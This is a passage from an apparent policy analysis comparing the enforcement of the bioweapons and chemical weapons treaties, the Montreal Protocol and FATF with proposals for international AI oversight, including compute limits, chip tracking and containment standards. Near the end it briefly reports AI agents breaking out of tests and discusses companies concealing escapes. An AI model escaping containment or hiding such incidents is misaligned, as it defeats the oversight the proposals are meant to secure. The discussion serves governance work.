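The BWC bans germs and toxins in types or amounts that have no peaceful justification. It has no lists of controlled agents, no compulsory declarations and no inspectors. Since 1987 members have agreed to exchange yearly reports on matters such as high-security laboratories, but many do not submit them, and nobody checks those that are submitted.

A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Russia did this in 2022, alleging that the United States and Ukraine were running a weapons programme. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten Council members abstained. Even a false accusation does damage, because an innocent government has no recognised way to clear itself.

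The Soviet Union had exploited this. It signed the BWC in 1972 and was one of the treaty's three depositary governments. Around 1973 it set up Biopreparat, an outwardly civilian drug and vaccine organisation, to expand its secret weapons work. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons.

In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States accused the Soviet Union the next year of breaching the Biological Weapons Convention, but there was no procedure for sending inspectors, and some Western scientists found the meat story plausible. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, twenty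 years after the Soviet Union signed the convention. Independent scientists were then able to trace the victims and show that they had lived or worked downwind of the plant.

### Why the United States rejected the protocol

The revelations led BWC members to begin talks in 1995 on a protocol, a supplementary treaty that would have added some checking. By spring 2001 the chairman had a draft of about 200 pages, under which states would declare their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and certain production plants. A new organisation would visit some of these sites at random and investigate suspected breaches.

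On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol and said that rewording could not save it. He gave three main reasons. The protocol would not catch cheats, because a state could hide weapons work at an undeclared site or behind a legitimate purpose. It would give foreigners a view of American defences against germ weapons, and it would put the secrets of drug and biotechnology companies at risk. The United States was also concerned about pressure to relax its export controls. Because the talks worked by consensus, they collapsed.

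The first reason has some merit, because a visitor who finds anthrax in a vaccine laboratory learns very little. But a protocol could have been useful without catching every small laboratory. British and American experts who visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 saw enough to conclude that the Soviet Union had an offensive programme, even though their hosts hid a good deal. Random visits would probably have made a programme of that size much harder to run.

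The second reason looked more awkward a few weeks later. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and planned to make a more dangerous strain of anthrax, in the name of defence. The government considered this work legal, but visiting inspectors might have disagreed. This suggests that the government was protecting its freedom of action as well as its secrets.

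### Four staff and five days

The BWC got a secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, in 2006. It began with three staff and now has about four, compared with roughly 500 at the OPCW. The unit organises meetings and collects the yearly reports, but has no power to investigate.

In 2022 the members agreed to discuss verification again and set up a working group to consider measures "including possible legally binding measures" (mandate quoted in Arms Control Today, 2024). The group's December 2025 session ended without a final report. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), by August 2026 delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5 percent of a draft.

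That figure overstates the progress. Agreement on each paragraph lapses unless the members adopt the whole text, which any one of them can block. Iran and Russia have objected in recent sessions, and the United States questioned the words "legally-binding". Exporting and importing countries have been arguing for decades over controls on biological technology. Even if the members adopt the draft, its main step on verification is another working group, which the Review Conference would set up in 2027.

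The group's last session is due in Geneva from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) gives a more hopeful account of the recent compromises, but expresses doubt about whether they came quickly enough.

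### Does the comparison prove that inspectors work?

| Treaty | Is there a duty? | Precise enough to break? | Can others check it? | Who declares a breach? | What does a breach cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes | Yes, with listed chemicals and amounts | OPCW inspectors, though nobody has requested a challenge inspection | The members, by vote, after the OPCW's findings | Loss of voting rights, or referral to the Security Council |
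| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes | Only in clear cases, since much depends on purpose | No inspectors | Nobody in practice | Criticism, unless the Security Council acts |

The table seems to favour inspectors, and the history partly supports this, but the outcome may reflect the technology as much as the treaty, because governments agreed to inspectors for the weapons that were easier to inspect. A militarily useful stock of chemical weapons runs to many tonnes, and making it takes special plants that leave residues. A biologist can grow germs from a single vial in the same tanks that make vaccines, and kill them with heat before inspectors arrive.

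Governments also cared less about germ weapons than about chemical weapons in 1972. President Richard Nixon had already renounced germ weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use for them, so the United States gave up nothing by joining the treaty. Negotiators treated chemical weapons separately because they expected a chemical ban to need verification and take longer. Timing mattered too, because the Soviet Union refused foreign inspectors in the early 1970s but had accepted challenge inspections in principle by 1987. A chemical treaty signed in 1972 would probably have had no inspectors either.

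Inspectors did not prevent cheating either. Syria gassed its citizens while it was a member of the CWC. The BWC has a better record than its lack of inspectors would suggest. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, credits it with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. He may be right, though the same doubts about their military value would explain much of that outcome.

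The comparison is stronger evidence for a narrower claim, that inspectors establish facts sooner and while the accused government is still in power. The OPCW took three years to attribute the attacks of March 2017 to Assad's forces. Outsiders took thirteen years to settle what had happened at Sverdlovsk, and could do so only after the Soviet Union had ended.

### Why chemical companies let inspectors in

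For AI, the most useful difference is how the two industries responded. Chemical manufacturers joined the negotiations in the 1980s, let governments hold trial inspections at their plants and helped write the confidentiality rules. The American drug industry opposed random visits under the BWC protocol. Russian teams had visited Pfizer plants in 1994 under a separate agreement between Russia, Britain and the United States, and those visits had made the industry warier.

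Inspections threaten trade secrets less at chemical companies than at biotechnology companies. An inspector can confirm that a chemical plant is not making sarin without learning how it makes paint. In a biotechnology company, the organism and the way of growing it may be both what the inspector needs to examine and the company's most valuable secret. A frontier AI developer falls between the two. The amount of compute it uses is a physical quantity, rather like tonnes of chemicals, which is one reason *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites the CWC as a model for its plan to limit large training runs. But checking what a model can do, or how its developer trained it, would bring inspectors much closer to the developer's secrets.

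Lists also go out of date. CWC members took more than twenty years to change the treaty's schedules, and did so only after an assassination attempt. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect developers to need less compute over time for the same capability, so they propose that experts regularly revise the compute limit. An AI treaty could also copy the CWC's other safeguard, a general ban that still applies when the list is out of date.

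Chemical companies also had money at stake. The CWC forbids its members to trade Schedule 1 and, since 2000, Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. American exporters would therefore have lost sales if the United States had refused to join, and the industry's main trade association lobbied the Senate to ratify. The Senate agreed by 74 votes to 26, five days before the treaty took effect. The BWC protocol had no comparable trade penalty for countries that stayed out, so drug companies lost nothing by opposing inspections that put their secrets at risk.

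## The ozone treaty and the money-laundering task force: enforcement through trade and finance

The trade penalty that worried American chemical exporters was a fairly small part of the CWC, but two other arrangements rely much more on economic pressure. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet light. It bars members from trading the chemicals it controls with countries that reject its limits. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, has rules that aren't based on a treaty. It publishes a list of countries with weak controls, which makes foreign banks warier of those countries. Neither arrangement has inspectors who can demand entry or needs a Security Council vote to make a breach costly.

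### Limits that tighten without a new treaty

The protocol's main targets were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap and stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They drift up to the ozone layer, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. The protocol limits how much each country produces and also how much it consumes, under this definition:

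- consumption = production + imports − exports

A government therefore cannot meet its target by closing its own factories and buying CFCs abroad.

In 1987 the developed countries agreed only to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to stop completely by 2000, and in 1992 they brought that date forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

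They could move this fast partly because the protocol lets them tighten the limits on a chemical it already covers without ratification. The change binds all parties six months after the official notice. They try for consensus first, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes most of the developed countries voting and most of the developing countries voting. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. An AI treaty with a compute limit would probably need a similar procedure to keep the limit from going out of date the way the CWC's lists did.

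### The trade ban and the money

The UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) *Article 4* contains the trade rules now in force. From 1990, parties had to ban imports of the first group of controlled chemicals from non-parties, and from 1993 they had to ban exports to them. The original version, which UNEP also publishes, required only developing countries to ban these exports. Parties that accept the lists of products containing these chemicals must ban imports of those products from non-parties too. They must also discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals.

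A country that has joined the protocol but rejected an amendment counts as a non-party for the chemicals in that amendment. The parties can also exempt a non-party that keeps to the limits and submits its data, so the penalty depends on conduct as well as membership.

Without the ban, a country could stay out of the treaty and take over the CFC business that its neighbours were giving up. The ban cuts such a country off from foreign suppliers and customers, and from more of them as membership grows. South Korea seems to have joined in 1992 partly because it feared for its exports. Every UN member has since joined, so the parties have rarely had to enforce the ban. It looks like an exception to Chayes and Chayes's doubts about treaty sanctions.

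The threat was weaker against China and India, which had large home markets and could make CFCs themselves. They refused to join without financial help. In 1990 the parties set up the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries cover developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

The ban also does not cover goods that were made with CFCs but do not contain them, such as circuit boards that factories cleaned with the chemicals. The protocol required the parties to consider restricting these goods. Customs officers could hardly tell how a factory had cleaned a circuit board, and in 1993 the parties concluded that restrictions were not feasible.

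### When a member misses its target

Parties report their production and trade every year. They must also license imports and exports, according to the WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer*. If a country exceeds a limit, the treaty's secretariat or another party can refer it to an Implementation Committee of ten countries. A government can also report itself. The committee usually agrees a recovery plan with the government. The full meeting of the parties can then offer help, issue a caution or suspend treaty privileges, including those on trade.

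Russia tested this procedure in 1995, when it admitted that it could not stop making CFCs by the 1996 deadline. The other parties restricted its exports mostly to former Soviet republics, while foreign donors paid to close its factories. Production ended in 2000. The case is consistent with both theories of compliance. Russia lacked the means to comply, as Chayes and Chayes would expect, but the help came with a trade restriction.

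### The CFC-11 that nobody had reported

A more serious breach came to light in 2018, involving CFC-11, a chemical used mainly in insulating foam. Governments had reported almost no production of it since 2006. Old foam still leaks CFC-11, but scientists expected the amount in the air to fall at an increasing rate as the foam ran out. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the decline had instead slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, from an average of 54,000 tonnes in 2002–2012.

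Changes in air circulation could account for some of this, and Montzka and colleagues warned that the true rise might be only half as large. But circulation could not explain why the gap between concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres had widened by 50 percent, which pointed to a new source in the north. At an observatory in Hawaii, air with more CFC-11 had also begun to contain more of other industrial gases, particularly ones that eastern Asia emits in large amounts. For old foam to be the source, the share of the remaining CFC-11 escaping each year would have had to double in fifteen years, so illegal production was the most likely explanation.

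Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used frequent measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to narrow down the source. Eastern China emitted 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year more CFC-11 in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The increase in eastern China explained at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. The rest may have come from regions with too few measuring stations to tell.

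*New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*, from the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, describes the group's 2018 investigation on the ground, which found widespread illegal use of the chemical in the Chinese foam industry. According to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*, the evidence involved 18 companies. China's environment ministry disputed the atmospheric findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise penalties.

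The rise then reversed. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) reports that emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes (±6,000) in one year, to 52,000 tonnes in 2019, about the level before the rise. Eastern China accounted for roughly 60 percent (±30 percentage points) of the fall from the 2014–2017 average. The drop came before the pandemic, and Montzka and colleagues thought the probable cause was tougher enforcement in China and elsewhere. But Chinese inspectors had found only small amounts of illegal production, so it remains unclear who stopped and why. Foam made during the rise contains an estimated 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes of extra CFC-11, which will continue to leak.

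*Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*, published by NOAA, the American agency where Montzka works, presents the episode as a success. It was, but detection took about five years, and the parties do not appear to have formally found China in breach. The ban on trade with non-members did not apply to China, which was already a member. Public evidence embarrassed the Chinese government, which had the power to police its own factories and apparently chose to do so.

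### Was ozone an easy case?

Sceptics object that the Montreal Protocol succeeded because it required little. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to profit from selling replacements. In the 1980s the American government estimated that a phase-out's benefits, mainly fewer skin cancers, would far exceed its cost. In Downs and colleagues' terms, the treaty was fairly shallow for the United States.

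This explains the first step well, but it explains what followed less well. Replacements for many uses were not ready in 1987, and a fixed timetable gave companies a reason to develop them. Within five years, developed countries went from promising to halve their CFCs to promising to phase them out, and the ban and the fund brought in countries that cared less about ozone. Substitutes also did not remove the temptation to cheat, since foam makers went back to using CFC-11 after alternatives had been on sale for years.

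Still, no country had to give up refrigeration. The protocol is good evidence that a trade penalty can stop countries from undercutting a deal that most of them already want, but much weaker evidence that one could make a country give up something it cannot replace, such as a lead in AI.

### How FATF enforces rules that bind nobody

The G7, a group of large rich democracies, created FATF in 1989. Its forty recommendations include that governments should require banks to identify their customers, report suspicious payments and establish who really owns a company. The recommendations are not legally binding, so they score low on obligation on Abbott and Snidal's scales, but they are fairly precise, and governments let other countries' experts judge their compliance.

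*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, describes how a FATF evaluation works. A team of about five legal, financial and policing specialists from other countries typically spends ten working days in the country under evaluation. The government has to supply the documents they ask for and show that its system works in practice. At least 27 weeks later, FATF's members debate the report in a plenary meeting, which decides its final contents.

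FATF can place countries with serious weaknesses on one of two public lists, which it updates three times a year. Countries on the "grey list" have agreed to an action plan and accept closer monitoring. That list had 22 jurisdictions in February 2026, according to Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026). FATF added two and removed two in June, according to the US Treasury's *READOUT* (2026), and removed four more on 30 October, leaving 18. The "black list", for countries that have done too little to fix their problems, consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

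Côte d'Ivoire was one of the four removed in October. allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) reports that it spent two years on the list. During that time it tightened bank supervision, gave investigators better access to company ownership information, and prosecuted more money-laundering cases. FATF removed it after evaluators visited to check that the reforms were working.

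Grey-listing carries no legal penalty. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains that it does not by itself oblige American banks to run extra checks on every customer linked to a listed country. Banks often react anyway, because their own regulators can punish them for handling criminal money. HSBC paid American authorities $1.9 billion over such failings in 2012. Business with a small country is seldom worth the risk of such a penalty. Many banks also build the lists into their compliance software, so a new listing can trigger closer checks or lower limits almost automatically. Lagarda and Verastegui call this "market enforcement", a term they take from Morse.

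### What a listing costs

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, estimated how much foreign money countries lose when FATF lists them. It used quarterly data for 2000–2017 from 89 countries, most of them emerging or developing economies. FATF lists countries with weak institutions, and investors might avoid those countries anyway, so simply comparing listed and unlisted countries would mislead.

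To deal with this, Kida and Paetzold assembled 2,842 possible control variables, including exchange rates, credit ratings, American interest rates and combinations of these. They used double-selection lasso, a machine-learning method, to select the ones that helped predict either capital inflows or the listing itself. They then estimated the effect of being listed using an ordinary regression with those controls.

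Their main estimate is that inflows fell by 7.6 percent of GDP. The figure refers to quarterly GDP, so a country producing $10 billion a quarter would receive about $760 million less in each quarter around its listing. The size of the effect depends on how many quarters count as "around":

| Quarters counted before and after the announcement | Estimated fall in inflows, as a share of GDP | 95 percent confidence interval |
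|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 percent | 1.5 to 8.1 |
| 2 | 5.8 percent | 2.6 to 9.0 |
| 3 (main estimate) | 7.6 percent | 4.6 to 10.5 |
| 4 | 8.2 percent | 5.2 to 11.2 |

A wider window may capture investors who left early or reacted late, but it also picks up the effects of other causes. The data were also thin. Only 28 listed countries had enough data for the main analysis, and quarters counted as grey-listed made up about 0.7 percent of the observations. Kida and Paetzold note that only a quarter of emerging and developing economies suffered a larger quarterly fall during the global financial crisis, so the estimated effect seems large for a public notice. Several of the earlier studies they review found little or no effect.

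Lagarda and Verastegui studied 45 listed countries and estimated a smaller loss, between 1.3 and 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, or $130 million to $260 million in the same example. When they looked only for a sudden break at publication, they found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. The agreement between the two methods makes the smaller estimate more believable. They also found that countries recovered only 40 to 70 percent of the loss after leaving the list, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

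Some of the missing money may have moved into cash networks or cryptocurrency, which these figures do not capture. The studies also measure only the penalty from listing, and Lagarda and Verastegui acknowledge that their results do not show whether listing reduces money laundering.

### Paper reforms, poor countries and powerful members

A government can pass the right laws and open a new agency without catching any money launderers. Lagarda and Verastegui cite an argument by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues that listing traps developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance, at an economic cost. FATF's latest round of evaluations, which began in late 2025, therefore puts more weight on results. The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* quotes FATF's president, Giles Thomson, as saying that evaluators rated 84 percent of the outcomes they assessed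 in the least developed countries as having low effectiveness. Some of those ratings may reflect governments only pretending to comply, but some of these governments lack trained investigators and money.

The penalty also falls hardest on poorer countries. In Lagarda and Verastegui's data, the loss of inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies, especially those most open to trade and foreign capital. They also cite evidence that listed countries receive less aid. FATF has accepted part of this criticism. In October 2026 its members agreed to introduce tailored assessments for countries with little capacity, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026).

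The third complaint is that FATF spares its powerful members. In 2016 its evaluators gave the United States the lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies, but FATF did not list the country. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from a new duty to report their owners. FATF adopted its next evaluation of the United States in October 2026 and will publish it in December. How it treats this exemption will be a good test of the complaint.

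FATF has grey-listed some of its own members, including Turkey in 2021 and South Africa in 2023, so membership alone does not protect a country. But none of the eighteen jurisdictions now on the grey list is a full member in its own right. Even if FATF listed the United States, the listing might achieve little, because international banks need dollars and could hardly stop dealing with the country.

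| Arrangement | Is there a duty? | Precise enough to break? | Can others check it? | Who declares a breach? | What does a breach cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Yes, with yearly limits for each chemical | Yearly reports, and air measurements that need no permission | Meeting of the parties, on a committee's advice | Possible loss of trade privileges and funding |
| FATF recommendations | No | Partly, since evaluators also judge how well a system works | Foreign experts, with the government's cooperation | FATF's members, in plenary | Wary banks and lower inflows, with countermeasures in the worst cases |

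### Could access to chips and cloud services do the same?

Penalties of this kind need a market that other countries control, an evaluator that companies in that market trust, and few alternatives for a country that is shut out. The AI industry comes closest to meeting the first condition. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing, which lets developers rent chips over the internet. A few governments could therefore require countries to follow safety rules in order to get chips and cloud services, and the United States already restricts chip exports to China for its own reasons. A cloud provider can cut off a customer in a day, but chips already sold would keep working for years.

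AI security institutes test models, but no trusted body yet assesses whether countries supervise their developers properly. Some proposals for an international certification scheme would create one. Even then, chip suppliers might not drop a listed country. Banks do so to protect themselves from fines, but suppliers would lose sales and face no fine unless governments made them liable, for instance through export licences.

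Some countries have better alternatives than others. A Gulf state that wants to train large models would struggle without American chips. China makes its own chips and has a huge home market, as it did with CFCs, so it would probably again want something in return for joining. Any country can also download models with public weights, but that would not give it the ability to train better ones. The circuit-board problem would also arise with outsiders, because a customer cannot tell from using an AI service whether its developer ran the required tests.

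The United States would be the hardest country to penalise, because its companies control much of the market the penalty would depend on. Under the Montreal Protocol, the United States and Europe accepted earlier deadlines than developing countries, which made the trade ban easier to defend. If Washington restricted chips without accepting the same safety rules at home, other governments would have good reason to see the scheme as protection for American companies and to invest in their own supply. The best market penalty against American developers is the European Commission's power to order a model off the EU market.

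## Proposals for an international AI agency

A market penalty for lax AI rules would need a trusted evaluator, which does not exist yet. OpenAI proposed an international AI agency in May 2023, six months before the Bletchley summit. In *Governance of superintelligence*, three of its leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at almost everything.

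The international authority that Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI proposed in 2023 would cover any project above a certain level of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how they released their models. The three wanted to exempt less capable models, including OpenAI's own products at the time. They suggested that companies could start by voluntarily following rules that such an agency might one day impose.

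António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in June 2023 that he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one. In September 2024 his advisory body on AI recommended against creating an agency for the time being. In 2025 the General Assembly instead set up a regular dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel, which can study AI but has no inspectors. The panel released its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

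### Seven jobs for an institution

People who call for "an IAEA for AI" often have different institutions in mind. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible institutions: a commission to establish the scientific facts, an organisation to set standards and monitor compliance, a partnership to spread access to AI, and a joint laboratory for safety research. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews earlier proposals and groups them under seven functions.

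| Function | A familiar example | What AI had by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Establish scientific consensus | The UN's climate panel | The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report |
| Build political consensus | UN climate conferences | The AI summits and the UN dialogue |
| Coordinate national rules | The UN's civil aviation agency | A network of AI security institutes |
| Enforce standards and restrictions | The IAEA and the OPCW | No international body |
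| Respond to emergencies | The World Health Organization | No dedicated body |
| Carry out joint research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | No laboratory on that scale |
| Share benefits and access | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries | Voluntary programmes |

Only the fourth function could by itself make a commitment enforceable. The others can help, because inspectors need agreed science to know what to look for and poorer countries may want something in return for joining.

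### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would work much like FATF. It would set minimum standards for how governments oversee civilian AI, then certify each jurisdiction that met them. National regulators would oversee the companies.

Any state could join. If the organisation found a country's oversight too weak, it would refuse or withdraw that country's certification. Certified countries would then ban imports of goods whose supply chains included any AI from that country, and could also stop selling it specialised chips. This would not require a Security Council vote, because each government would apply the penalties through its own trade law.

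The plan gives companies a reason to want their government to supervise them, since they would lose customers abroad if it did not. But the import ban is extremely broad. A foreign firm might have used AI to design a car part or write an invoice, and customs officers could not detect this, just as they could not tell how a factory had cleaned its circuit boards. Governments would probably have to limit the ban to AI services and a few products.

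Trager and colleagues also leave much of the content of the standards to later negotiation. If the standards required a regulator only to review dangerous models, a certified country could review one and still let its developer release it. The severity of the penalty also depends on which countries join first. A ban would hurt almost any country if the European Union and the United States imposed it, but not if only a group of small economies did.

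### An agency backed by chips

Belfield proposes combining an inspectorate with control of the chip supply. Governments would first require domestic developers to report any training run above 10^26 FLOP, five times his figure for GPT-4. Regulators would later require a risk assessment before such a run, and developers might eventually need their approval to begin. Regulators would also decide whether a developer could release the finished model.

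Auditors would look for unreported training runs in anonymised reports on how large data centres use their chips. One method Belfield describes is to send a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an unreported run, but the auditor would not learn what the chip is doing.

An International AI Agency would then check whether each country enforced such rules. It would grow out of the existing network of AI security institutes, which would develop common safeguards through the AI summits. Monitoring would follow, and then trial inspections of data centres. The agency would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, as the IAEA does with nuclear technology.

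The penalty would come from a separate Secure Chips Agreement, which Belfield compares to the NPT. States whose regulation the agency had not certified could not import advanced chips. Members would give every chip an identity number, record who owned it and carry out random audits, then perhaps add security features to the chips. Belfield considers this more practical than controlling nuclear goods, because many stages of chip production involve only one to three companies.

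Belfield's plan is more precise than Trager and colleagues' because compute is easier to count than AI in a supply chain, but it depends heavily on the assumption that the best models will keep needing enormous amounts of compute. He acknowledges that his case would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced that need, or if developers learned to spread training over many sites. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points to DeepSeek, which released a strong model in January 2025 despite severe export restrictions. American prosecutors also broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months.

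Political changes have also damaged the plan's first step. When Belfield wrote in September 2024, an American executive order required companies to report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The summits, which Belfield expected to develop safeguards, turned to other subjects.

O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which Hatz summarises, proposes a similar exchange. Participating states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly restrict supplies to countries that stayed out. The name comes from Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace, but in O'Keefe's proposal regulation comes first.

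### A treaty to stop superintelligence

In late 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that believes superintelligence would probably kill everyone, published a much more demanding draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to other states, and its members would halt work towards superintelligence until they knew how to build it safely.

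The draft treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP and allow those between 10^22 and 10^24 only under supervision. According to Belfield, training GPT-4 took twenty times the upper limit, so the treaty would ban runs as large as one OpenAI had completed by early 2023. People could keep using existing models that were safe. Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes compliance with the limits harder to check.

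Under the draft, a technical body would track chips and inspect facilities, and members would decide how to respond to a breach. Responses range from sanctions to cyberattacks or military strikes on computing facilities, including those of countries outside the treaty. Such attacks pose a legal problem because the UN Charter allows states to use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and a group of countries cannot give itself wider rights against a non-member by signing a treaty.

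This is by far the deepest of the proposals in Downs and colleagues' terms, and MIRI has matched it with the most severe penalties, as Downs and colleagues' theory would require. The draft gives unusually specific numbers. Its research ban is vaguer, because a discovery that makes small models more efficient might also bring superintelligence closer, and someone would have to decide which work to forbid. MIRI believes the limits would be sufficient if states adopted them now, but accepts that new training methods could undermine them and that the political will does not yet exist.

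### The Finnish-Norwegian call

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all conditionally supported a joint pause, but they had left open who would decide when to start or end one. Governments took up part of that question in September, after AI agents broke out of several tests.

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched an appeal for control of frontier AI models on 21 September (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Its 22 original signatories came from the European Commission and 20 countries: Finland, Norway, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The Dutch government's version, published a day later, listed 21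 countries and the Commission (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026), probably because the appeal remained open to new signatures.

The leaders asked companies to develop safety protocols with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give all regions access to expertise. They asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models crossed capability thresholds.

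Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reported that Støre compared the institution to the IAEA. The proposed body would have considerably less power. The IAEA carries out inspections, while this body would "enable" them, which could mean only publishing methods for others to use. It would convene governments after a model crossed a threshold, but the leaders did not ask for the power to stop the developer.

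Some press reports made the appeal sound stronger than it was. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* described an institution that would set binding standards and carry out checks, but the Finnish text does not use the word "binding". The "mandatory" testing is part of the protocols that companies would develop themselves, and the leaders did not say who would require it. The appeal created no agency and specified no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out.

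The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed when the Dutch published their version. Without the United States and China, the signatories govern few of the leading developers. They still have some power, because the Netherlands could restrict ASML's exports and the Commission controls access to the EU market. A smaller group with these two powers could start a certification scheme, but the leaders did not propose using either.

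France was more willing in November, when it launched the Paris Call and cited the Finnish-Norwegian appeal as groundwork. But according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the participants assigned oversight to "competent national authorities", assisted by independent evaluators. They also agreed to publish evaluation results, except for sensitive findings, in a standard format in a shared public repository. This could make national tests easier to compare without creating an agency.

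The published copies of the Paris Call differ. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian copy omits the word. The Canadians noted that the statement was still being updated, so the omission may be due to an editing delay. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French announcement contained neither a timetable nor sanctions, and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, defended each state's freedom to monitor models in its own way. Britain plans to make AI a priority when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

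### The scientists' narrower request

In an open letter in October, scientists asked for less than the Finnish-Norwegian leaders did, and made clearer requests. The news site Arab48 (2026) counted 406 names on the published list, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The letter focused on containment, which means limiting what an AI system can reach from the computers it runs on. Developers can attempt this even if they cannot predict how a model will behave.

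The scientists recommended that developers start by "air-gapping" models capable of cyberattacks, which means running them on computers with no connection to outside networks. Reuters reported that they wanted this done under independent oversight. A new international body would set containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents. Reporting to the body would be compulsory, and it would eventually make the registry public. Common standards could later allow models some outside access, since a model with no connections can do little useful work for customers.

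Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist who signed, compared the registry to the way aviation learns from accidents. He argued that countries could cooperate on reporting without adopting identical regulations. This makes the proposal easier to accept than a limit on training. The registry would also produce information that an agency with wider powers could use later.

However, reporting would become compulsory only if governments passed laws or signed a treaty, and the letter's signatories left the design to consultations with governments and technical experts. It is still undecided who would punish a company that concealed an escape, or how to handle the harder case of a company that reports promptly but allows a second escape a month later. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had discussed a somewhat different body with other G7 ministers in September, a technology stability board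 that would assess models, but it remained an idea.

| Proposal | Is there a duty? | Precise enough to break? | Can others check it? | Who declares a breach? | What does a breach cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
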